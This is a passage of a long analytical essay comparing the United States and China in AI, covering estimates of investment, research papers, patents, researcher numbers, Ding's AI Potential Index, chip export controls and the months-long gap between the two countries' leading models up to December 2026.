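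ABI Research's figure of $7.4 billion is close to the Zero2IPO estimate. The Wuzhen Institute's figure is $15.7 billion, and Tng and George's is $17.9 billion. Estimates of the Chinese total for 2018 differed by a factor of nearly five, so the choice of estimate could decide which country came first.

### What the 2017 peak owed to a few companies

Much of China's AI funding in 2017 went to computer vision, particularly face recognition, which Chinese public agencies and payment companies were buying. Peng listed three rounds totaling $1.245 billion in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding*: $460 million for Face++ (also known as Megvii), $410 million for SenseTime and $375 million for CloudWalk.

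CB Insights put China's share of world funding ten percentage points above that of the United States, a lead of about $1.5 billion on a total of $15.2 billion. Peng's article on the same report gave the total as just over $12.5 billion, which would make the lead about $1.25 billion. On either total, the two countries would have been roughly level without these three rounds. ABI Research put China's lead at $0.5 billion, and the Face++ round alone accounted for nearly all of it.

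Still, the three rounds were only about a sixth of what CB Insights counted for China. The largest recipient may have been ByteDance, which owned the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin. CB Insights included it in its 2018 list of 100 promising AI companies, published by Fortune (2018), where it had the most funding, at $3.1 billion. ABI Research also named it as the best-funded Chinese AI start-up. Neither source gives dates for the funding. If ByteDance raised most of it in 2017, it accounted for more than half of ABI Research's Chinese total, and which country led depended on whether ByteDance counted as an AI company.

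Of the 100 companies on the same Fortune list, 76 were American, which is a useful check on the headline. CB Insights chose the companies partly by the quality of their investors, so the list reflects its judgement of their promise and is hardly an independent test. Still, the list suggests that American investors were backing many companies while Chinese investors concentrated on a few.

Chinese companies did not clearly raise more than American ones even in face recognition. According to Arnold's figures for security and biometrics, the category that includes it, Chinese companies raised $5.6 billion in 50 deals from 2015 to 2019, and American companies raised $6.1 billion in 399. The category made up 13% of disclosed AI investment in China and 7% in the United States.

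### After the boom

In September 2020, CSET's *Tracking AI Investment* corrected the 2018 picture. It estimated that the Chinese market had grown about fivefold between 2015 and 2017 and then fallen back to near its 2015 level, though Arnold's table shows it still 71% above that level in 2019. American investment nearly tripled from 2015 to 2019. Arnold thought the Chinese boom had prompted many of the media claims that China was outspending the United States, and he advised American policymakers not to panic.

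CSET counted more kinds of deal than CB Insights did. Its totals include private equity and acquisitions as well as venture capital, and counting acquisitions lowers China's share considerably. Outside China, buyers may have spent more on acquiring AI companies than venture investors put into them. CSET thought Chinese limits on foreign investment might partly explain the difference. Whether acquisitions belong in the total is debatable, because when Google buys a start-up, most of the money goes to the previous shareholders, and the start-up's engineers don't necessarily get a larger budget.

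CB Insights reached a similar result for 2019 without changing its approach so visibly. China had 13% of the world's AI deals that year and 11% of the money, according to CB Insights figures in the South China Morning Post's *China's AI start-ups are closing more funding deals*. Its share of deals had risen since 2017, while its share of the money had fallen from 48%. Either China's enormous funding rounds had stopped or American ones had outgrown them, and the typical Chinese start-up was probably not doing much worse than before.

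It is less clear when Chinese investment began to fall. CSET dated the fall to 2018, but ABI Research reported that Chinese investment rose by 54% that year, and Tng and George's figures show it rising from $11.5 billion in 2017 to a peak of $17.9 billion in 2018, then falling to $10.6 billion in 2019. By those two counts, China lost first place, if it ever held it, because American investment grew faster. ABI Research reported that American investment rose by 120% in 2018, with large sums going to self-driving companies such as Cruise and Zoox.

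ABI Research gave several reasons for China's difficulties in 2019. The face-recognition companies had already won their home market and were finding it hard to sell abroad. Chinese manufacturers had cheap labour, so they had less need to automate. The trade war was making American technology harder to obtain.

American investors also funded part of the boom. CSET later found that they took part in deals worth $40.2 billion with Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or 37% of the total those companies raised, according to China Banking News. The $40.2 billion includes money from other investors in the same deals, so the Americans' own contribution was smaller. Chinese investors put far less into American companies, and in 2019 they joined 2% of American AI deals. The amounts raised by each country's companies therefore don't reliably show how much each country's investors contributed.

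Chinese AI investment recovered to a new peak of $23.3 billion in 2021, by Tng and George's count, then fell by two-thirds in two years. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* attributes the decline to a series of government decisions, including asset-management rules in 2018 that restricted the largest source of private domestic funding and a crackdown on technology companies in 2021. Foreign money also left, and the share of China's venture capital raised by dollar-denominated funds fell from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

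### The gap in 2025 and what it leaves out

By 2025 the two countries were no longer close in private AI investment. Stanford HAI reports $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China that year, a ratio of 23 to 1. The figures come from the data company Quid and cover AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Tng and George give a similar figure for China in 2025, $10.5 billion, though investment databases usually disagree more than this.

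A few large rounds now distort the American total, much as they distorted the Chinese one in 2017. OpenAI's $40 billion round was more than three times what all Chinese AI companies raised in the year. Worldwide, 28 of the 5,505 deals that Quid recorded exceeded $1 billion. From 2013 to 2025, American AI companies raised 5.7 times as much as Chinese ones, or about 4 times as much if 2025 is excluded. But the American lead doesn't depend only on giant rounds. Quid counted 1,953 newly funded AI companies in the United States and 161 in China, fewer than in Britain.

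Chinese investment may be picking up. Tng and George counted $9.1 billion in 2026 up to 12 April, almost as much as in all of 2025. Rokid, which makes augmented-reality gadgets, received $2 billion of the 2026 money.

According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), which presents CSET's newer figures, this kind of count excludes government funding, companies' internal research and capital spending, and all publicly traded companies. Excluding government funding matters more for China because of its guidance funds, although the databases do include some state money. Tng and George found government-linked investors in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten per year before 2018.

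Neither country's total included large companies' own spending, which was already the bigger omission in 2018. Columbus, in *McKinsey's State Of Machine Learning & AI, 2017*, summarised a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that technology giants, including Google and Baidu, had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, nine-tenths of it on research and deployment. ABI Research put all venture investment in AI start-ups that year at $4 billion. CB Insights was therefore comparing the two countries on a small part of the money going into AI.

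Private investment totals still leave out what companies spend from their own budgets. In 2025 Alibaba announced plans to invest more than 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, according to Caixin Global's *Two Giants Compete for Position in AI* (2025). That is nearly $18 billion a year from one listed company, well above the $12.4 billion that private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2025. American companies also spend heavily outside these totals, so adding corporate budgets would not necessarily narrow the gap between the two countries.

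DeepSeek shows what a deal database can miss. Its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 27 January 2025, before any outside investment in the company that PitchBook or Digital Today records. PitchBook lists a $700 million raise that August, but in May 2026 Digital Today described the Big Fund as leading DeepSeek's first outside round. Unless the August money came from DeepSeek's own owners, one of these accounts is wrong.

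## Papers, patents and researchers

China had a stronger and older claim to lead in research papers than in investment. Its researchers had published more AI papers each year than American researchers since about 2006. But in 2018 the United States still led on most measures of how influential each country's papers were, and in the main estimates of how many AI researchers each country had.

### Why two counts of papers differed threefold

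Tsinghua University's 2018 report counted 369,588 Chinese AI papers and 327,034 American ones from 1997 to 2017, according to China Banking News. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, counted 134,990 Chinese papers and 106,600 American ones from 1998 to 2017, according to Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019). Tsinghua's count covers one more year, which is too little to explain the difference between the two counts.

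The main reason is probably that nobody agrees on the boundary between AI and the rest of computing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, de Kleijn-Lloyd (2019), an Elsevier executive, described how the company's staff collected characteristic terms from research, teaching, patents and the media, and trained a classifier to identify AI papers in Scopus, Elsevier's database. They found a little over 60,000 AI papers worldwide in 2017. Cady and Etzioni, writing for the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, instead used a subject label in a Microsoft database and found more than 143,000 in 2018 (*China May Overtake US in AI Research*, 2019). Elsevier put the field's growth at about 12% a year, so most of the difference must come from definitions and databases.

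Tsinghua's method is less clear, and Cady and Etzioni could not work it out either. Tsinghua's totals were 2.7 times Elsevier's for China and 3.1 times for the United States. If Tsinghua had mainly added Chinese material, China's multiple would have been the larger one. The similar multiples suggest that Tsinghua used a wider definition or a larger database, which affected both countries about equally.

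A different definition of AI research can also reverse the ranking. Digital Science's *Research on artificial intelligence*, which covers fields from machine learning to computational mathematics, counts more than 772,000 papers from American institutions over roughly the decade to 2023 and about 465,000 from Chinese ones. Language may also matter, since Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) uses CSET data that include papers in Chinese, whereas Stanford HAI counts only papers in English.

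Twenty-year totals also hide when China moved ahead. De Kleijn-Lloyd's slides give each country's share of the world's AI papers by period:

| Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 9% | 25% |
| 2003–2007 | 18% | 20% |
| 2008–2012 | 26% | 15% |
| 2013–2017 | 24% | 17% |

An excess of conferences inflated the Chinese figure for 2008–2012, according to Elsevier's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), a digest of the same study. Even so, China's lead predates its national AI plan by about a decade. In 2013–2017, China published about 40% more papers than the United States. Its lead is only 13% in Tsinghua's totals, which include the years when American researchers published more.

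### Citations

Citation impact measures how often other papers cite a body of research. Elsevier divided the citations each paper received by the average for comparable papers, so a score of 1.0 is average. American and European scores were fairly stable over the two decades. China's rose quickly but remained comparatively low. NCSES, the US government's science-statistics agency, took Elsevier's results to suggest that American AI research had more impact.

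Companies contributed to the American advantage. Academics and company researchers jointly wrote nearly 9% of American AI papers, and these joint papers had more than three times the world average citation impact. In China, their share was below the world average of 3%.

Tsinghua nevertheless put China first in highly cited papers, with 2,349 to America's 2,241. This is compatible with Elsevier's result, because a country that publishes more can have more highly cited papers and still have a lower average. If Tsinghua's counts all cover the same years, the shares of papers that were highly cited were nearly equal, at 0.64% for China and 0.69% for America. Cady and Etzioni pointed out that Tsinghua had compared AI papers with papers from all of computer science, so trends elsewhere in computing could have affected the result.

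A low citation score doesn't necessarily mean poor work. Elsevier suggested that Chinese research might have a regional reach rather than a global one. De Kleijn-Lloyd compared this to Kaggle, an American website for data-science competitions. Only 3% of respondents to a Kaggle user survey were from China, but Chinese programmers had many competition sites of their own. Citation scores can also overstate the influence of a country whose researchers mostly cite each other. Georg Stieler, a consultant working in China, said that China fell behind the United States after adjustment for self-citation and journal reputation, but the article quoting him gave no figures.

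### Conference presentations

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers choose the papers, so counting accepted papers gives a measure of quality without the wait for citations. Ding used figures from a Japanese government institute for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Between 2010 and 2015, the share of presentations by researchers at American institutions fell from 55.2% to 48.4%, while the share by those at Chinese institutions rose from 12.1% to 20.5%. China's count more than tripled, from 42 to 138, and the American count grew by 70%.

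These figures count authors more than papers, since one presentation with several co-authors could add several to the total. They are also based on where people worked, so a Chinese graduate at Stanford counted as American. They come from one conference, three years before Ding's study, and he accepted that they might no longer describe the field.

The American lead was larger among more selectively chosen papers. At the conference now called NeurIPS, reviewers chose only about 1% of submissions for oral presentation, and few of those papers came from Chinese companies or institutions, according to *The Talent* by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former think tank on the Chinese economy. By 2025 Chinese universities had become much more prominent at the conference. Tsinghua was the most common author affiliation on accepted papers, followed by Google and two other Chinese universities,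 according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

### Patents

Tsinghua also ranked China first in AI patents, slightly ahead of the United States and Japan. According to China IP News, the three countries together had 74% of the world total. The article refers to patents as both published and filed, so the count probably included applications not yet approved.

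Stanford HAI counts only granted AI patents, which gives a quite different picture of the earlier years. The American share of grants peaked at 42.8% in 2015, when China's was probably still below 20%. In 2024, China had 74.2% of the world's newly granted AI patents and the United States had 12.1%.

A patent count is a poor guide to whether the inventions are useful, but citations from later patents give a rough measure. American patents received 51.9% of the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese ones 29.8%. Stanford HAI contrasts the American figure with the country's 12.1% share of patents, but that share covers a single year of grants, while the citations are to patents granted over 15 years. American patents made up much more of the total in the early years, and those older patents have had the most time to collect citations.

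The share of patents with no citations ten years after publication is a fairer measure, because it compares patents of the same age. That share is about 19% for American AI patents and 44% for Chinese ones. This supports the view that the typical American patent has more influence, though citation habits differ between countries.

Inventors everywhere mostly cite patents from their own country, so citations from abroad might be a better test of influence. American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones much less, according to Stanford HAI. This could mean that Chinese inventions are influential abroad, or that American applicants cite more of everything, since American law requires them to disclose relevant earlier work they know about.

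### The Allen Institute's forecast

Cady and Etzioni ranked each year's AI papers by citations, as a measure of how much other researchers used them, and calculated the American and Chinese shares of the top 50%, 10% and 1%. The American share of the top 10% fell from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5%. They fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and projected that China would move ahead in the top 50% in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025.

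These results are uncertain partly because the data dated from February 2019, when papers from 2018 had had little time to collect citations, and Cady and Etzioni relied on the database's estimates. They also assigned institutions to countries partly by web address, counting any with an address ending in .com or .edu as American. This misclassified Alibaba, a Chinese company, but such errors affected few papers. Microsoft's large research laboratory in Beijing was missing, perhaps because of a fault in the data.

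The forecast for the broader groups, the top 50% and top 10% of papers, was probably right. In 2024 Chinese papers received 20.6% of all AI citations and American papers 12.6%, by Stanford HAI's count. Total citations test the forecast only indirectly, but a lead of that size would be surprising if China were still behind in both groups.

Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year. It credits a joint paper to every country involved, so the country totals can add up to more than 100.

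| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

The United States was therefore still ahead in 2024, although a straight line through the four gaps would put China in front among papers from 2025. That closely matches the 2019 forecast, but the test is imperfect because a hundred papers were about 0.04% of the 258,000 published in 2024, a far smaller group than the top 1%. The 2024 list will also change as citations accumulate.

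Some of the American decline in these lists may also reflect companies' growing secrecy about their research. Companies alone wrote 19 of the top 100 papers from 2022 but only six from 2024, although they produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025.

China produced 17.8% of AI publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%. Both shares are too low because Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39.3% of publications. Among those it could place, China had about 29% and the United States about 12%. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of publications suggests that the average American paper still received about 50% more citations than the average Chinese one, though the missing affiliations make this a rough estimate.

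### How many researchers each country had

Ding's figures for AI researchers, 78,700 in the United States and 39,200 in China, came from a report by Tencent and IT Juzi. The report focused on employees of AI companies, so it may have included people who did no research and missed many who worked at universities. Ding called the people counted "researchers" in one place and "AI experts" in another.

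Tsinghua's report put the totals much lower, at 28,536 for the United States and 18,232 for China. Diffbot, an American data company, counted almost 221,600 people with machine-learning skills in the United States, nearly eight times Tsinghua's figure. None of these totals is very reliable, but both sources that directly compared the two countries put the United States ahead by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

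The gap was wider among senior researchers. About half of AI researchers in the United States had more than ten years' work experience, compared with a quarter in China. If those proportions hold for Tencent's totals, the United States had about four times as many experienced researchers. Using a different method, Tsinghua found that China had only a fifth as many high-level researchers as the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s AI industry gets most funding, lags US*.

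Synced's *New Report Says Chinese AI Is Rich in Funding* (2018) explains that Tsinghua judged researchers by the H-index. A researcher with an H-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Since such a record takes years to build, the measure favours countries with older research communities. China's deficit on this measure in 2018 was partly due to its younger research community, and some of it was likely to disappear as its researchers gained experience.

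### Where they came from and where they worked

Many of the researchers who put the United States ahead had grown up in China. MacroPolo (2019) examined papers from NeurIPS 2018 and found that Chinese-born researchers, wherever they lived, did about 9% of the most elite work and about 25% of the work in the tier below. MacroPolo's later talent tracker used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. The 2019 tracker covered 675 authors of papers accepted by NeurIPS. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for NeurIPS 2022.

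The table combines figures from MacroPolo, Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), and Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

| Authors of NeurIPS papers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| At US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
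| Chinese-educated share of those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| US-educated share of those at US institutions | 31% | 37% |

In 2019, 56% of the Chinese-educated researchers worked at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. The 2022 study gave no equivalent figures, but the American share can be estimated from the table. US institutions had 42% of the researchers in the sample, and 38% of those were Chinese-educated. That is 16% of the whole sample, or about a third of all the Chinese-educated researchers. The same calculation for 2019 also gives 16% of the sample, so almost all the growth in the Chinese-educated share came from researchers who worked outside the United States, mostly in China.

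NeurIPS had grown in the meantime, from 1,428 accepted papers to 2,671, and its acceptance rate had risen from 21.6% to 25.6%. The 2022 sample was therefore a little less selective, which could account for part of the change. Counting NeurIPS papers may also understate China's strength, since Elsevier found that Chinese AI research concentrated on computer vision, which has large conferences of its own.

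The trend has continued since then, though more slowly. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 had begun their careers in China, according to an Economist analysis reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

Chinese-educated researchers already in the United States have mostly stayed, despite visa delays, failed prosecutions of Chinese scientists and the pandemic. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 in the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

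Ten people can still matter a great deal. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. American start-ups now build products on Kimi.

DeepSeek shows how much China can do with researchers who never left the country. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned. This is consistent with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will include many returnees and few of the people who stayed in America.

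Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. More still arrive than leave, but the 12-month average net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

Stanford HAI says that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, with 220,520 authors and inventors. But the company that supplied these data identifies talent only outside China, so the data cannot show which of the two countries has more. City AM reports that, according to Digital Science's data, China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

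## Combined scores: chips, data and overall capability

In his March 2018 study, Ding combined several ingredients of a country's AI into a single number, the AI Potential Index, which estimates the country's share of the world's total AI capability. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. Axios reported the result under the headline *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says*, and Ding told the outlet that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown".

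"Half as good" was a loose description, because the index measures what goes into AI systems, not how well they work. Ding considered the index a rough guess and thought the relative sizes of the scores mattered more than the exact figures.

### How the index works

Ding scored each country on the four inputs he called drivers: hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. For each driver, he used figures available for both countries and converted them into shares of the world total. Where he had several figures, he averaged them.

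| Driver | Share of the world total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| | Funding of FPGA chip-makers, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| | Driver score | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 (also the driver score) | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
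| | Driver score | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| | Funding of AI start-ups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| | Driver score | 25.9 | 41.1 |

The index is the average of the four driver scores:

- China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17
- United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

The drivers have equal weight, but the figures within them do not. The number of mobile phones makes up a quarter of the index, while start-up funding in 2017 makes up a twelfth. Even so, the funding figure has a large effect. Without it, China's score would be 14 and the American score 33. If it were the only figure for the commercial sector, the scores would be 23 and 32. China's potential was therefore between 44% and 71% of America's, depending on how much one exceptional year of investment should count.

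### How much data would have to matter

To test the view of Baidu's Qi Lu that data would decide the contest, Ding used the index to work out how important data would have to be for China to draw level. Suppose data has a weight of w and each of the other drivers has a weight of 1. China's other three scores add up to 48.5 and America's to 124.6, so the countries are level when

48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w

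This gives 14.5w = 76.1, so w is about 5.2. Ding instead multiplied the data score by x and divided the other scores by x. He found that x was 2.29, which makes data x², or again about 5.2, times as important as each of the others. His report says "over four times", which is true but a little low. With a weight of 5.2, data would account for 64% of the score, leaving 36% for chips, researchers and companies together.

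The result also depends on adding the scores up. Addition lets a country make up for missing chips with extra data, although a developer with no chips can't train anything. Multiplying the scores and taking the fourth root would penalise very low scores more heavily. This would affect the United States as well as China, because America's 5.5 for data is the lowest score in the table, below China's 5.8 for hardware. By this method China would have 15 and the United States 25, and the two would be level if data had only 2.6 times the weight of the other drivers.

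A bigger problem is that the mobile phone count is a poor stand-in for data. Ding used it because he could not find the American share of the world's data. He did have forecasts for China's share, one of 20% by 2020 from the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and another of 30% by 2030. The first matches China's share of mobile phones, but the American figure of 5.5% is almost certainly too low, since Google and Facebook were collecting data from users all over the world. If the true American share was 10%, data would need a weight of 7.6 for China to match the United States. At 15% the weight would be about 15, and at 20% no weight would be enough.

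A smaller fault is that Ding's 416.7 million American "users" outnumber the American population, so the figure must count subscriptions. Another is that the two countries' shares imply different world totals, 7.0 and 7.6 billion. Using the larger total for both would reduce China's share to 18.5% and raise the necessary weight to 5.9.

Counting phones may also have understated China's advantage. Ding cited a 2017 report that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans, and each payment leaves a record of what somebody bought. But those records came from one country, and Axios pointed out that such data is narrow. The records would help a company predict what people in Shanghai will buy but would be much less useful for most other kinds of AI.

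### Chips before and after the export controls

Hardware was China's weakest driver. Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and its trade deficit in them had more than doubled since 2005. China depended on imports most for GPUs. Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in GPUs, but none of the ten largest Chinese ones did. Six of those Chinese companies specialised in chips built for a fixed task, which are fast but can't adapt when the software changes.

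The index does not capture this well. Its second hardware figure, for FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture), compares the money raised by just two companies in each country. Ding could have made China look much stronger by counting supercomputers. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest and the United States had 168. But most were designed for other scientific work, and Ding doubted that they mattered much for AI at the time.

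In 2018 the US government was still asking for comments on whether to control exports of AI chips. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), American-led restrictions also block China's access to the machines that make such chips. In an average like Ding's, strong drivers can offset a weak one. The average does not account for whether a rival government can cut off the supply of chips.

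Chinese developers partly got round the controls by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened the rules on such rentals. Zhipu AI, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips, while data centres in the region have spare capacity. The delays and the spare capacity suggest that the new rules are having an effect.

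Chinese chips cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 35–50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the work. The Huawei chip also has half as much memory and moves data in and out of it about a fifth as fast. To match the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia chip, a Chinese data centre would need roughly 17 to 25 of Huawei's.

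China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the extra electricity doesn't help much while advanced chips and memory are scarce. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, while Huawei's provide a small but growing share.

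The United States also depends on imports. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Ding's 50% figure for American semiconductor production probably counted sales by American companies, wherever their suppliers made the chips.

It is hard to tell how far the controls have held China back, because nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have built without them. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the first model's abilities at much lower cost, makes the question harder. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies said that Chinese developers had used distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that it explains their progress. If distillation does explain much of that progress, Chinese models are better than China's own chips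 and research would allow, and their quality is weak evidence of whether the chip controls have failed.

### Comparing the models themselves

Ding had to rely on inputs partly because there was no good way to compare the two countries' AI systems in general. Developers have since built language models that can answer questions, write computer code and do many other tasks, so researchers can now give Chinese and American models the same work and compare the results.

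The United States leads in the number of notable models, with 50 in 2025 to China's 30, according to Stanford HAI. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models for advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. A model with authors in both countries counts for both. The totals also depend on a few companies. OpenAI and Google released 31 notable models between them, and Alibaba released 11.

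A better-known comparison uses Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, which produces ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points (0.4%) behind the best American model in February 2025. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, which put it 39 points (2.7%) ahead of the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. Stanford HAI concluded from this that the difference between the two countries had "effectively closed".

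That conclusion is too strong, because voters reward answers they like and may not notice a difference in ability on hard problems. A study that Stanford HAI cites also found that developers can raise a model's rating by training it on Arena data, without making it better in general.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was less favorable to China. Epoch AI found that the most capable model at any given time since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

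The most recent estimate is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, while customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a public closed model had matched or beaten its score on the Progress Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind closed models.

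Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true gap between the laboratories could therefore be more or less than three months, depending on which country's companies wait longer to release their models.

### Why percentages and months disagree

A percentage gap between Arena ratings has no clear meaning, because how often one model is predicted to beat another depends only on the difference in points. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, that prediction would be the same, but the percentage gap would rise from 2.7% to 8.4%.

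The same problem affects test scores. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 8% fewer points than Claude Fable 5.2, the leading model. On the same company's Intelligence Index, Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi scored 47 and Claude 65, or 28% fewer points for Kimi. The percentages differ because the two indexes use different tests and scales.

Changes to a test can also look like changes in the models. At the start of September 2026, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Kimi later trailed by 18 points. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse. It is impossible to tell from the two figures how much of the change came from the models rather than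 the tests.

Months are easier to interpret, because they show roughly how long a country has before its rival can do the same thing. But the amount of progress in a month varies. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months, or 8 index points, behind closed ones on average since January 2026. It also found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points would take seven months. For both to be right, the frontier must recently have moved much faster, at about 24 points a year.

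So the gap between two countries can shrink when measured in time while growing when measured in ability. DeepSeek-R1 was almost level with the best American model on Arena when it came out in January 2025, yet it was 130 days behind by Raschka's method. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026, but it trailed by a larger percentage on the Progress Index than R1 had on Arena. Part of this contrast comes from using two different tests, but faster progress at the frontier would produce the same pattern.

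The lag in months also depends on the day of measurement and the rule for matching models. Kimi's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its release, though the model hadn't changed. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three matching rules in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*: measure from the nearest frontier model above, measure from the nearest one below, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results. Raschka used the model above, which gives the shortest lag. Claude Fable 5 had passed Amazon Ergo's lower score 177 days before 3 December but had not reached Kimi's, so measuring from the model below would give a lag between 93 and 177 days.

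The choice of test probably matters most. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so private tests are the better guide.

Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, for example, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's measure of intelligence in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by September. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that it was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. In July, British and American government institutes also tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, in which a model must turn a known software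 flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

The main estimates in months are these:

| Source | Models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
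| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed models, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 and the closed frontier, July 2026 | at least 4, probably 6 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed, by the length of task they can do, September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier, December 2026 | 3 |

Most of the 2026 figures for the lag are between three and seven months, whereas the British institute had estimated six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag has probably shortened, but it would be rash to assume that it will soon disappear. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on the Intelligence Index and projected that open models would catch up on about 3 December. Dborin distrusted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka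 still found a lag of 93 days.

### Kai-Fu Lee's forecasts

Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China, expected China to do much better than Ding's index suggested. In talks about his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he compared data to oil and China to Saudi Arabia. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, Lee thought China could pass the United States in business AI in as few as two years. Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018) gave the forecast as "within a decade".

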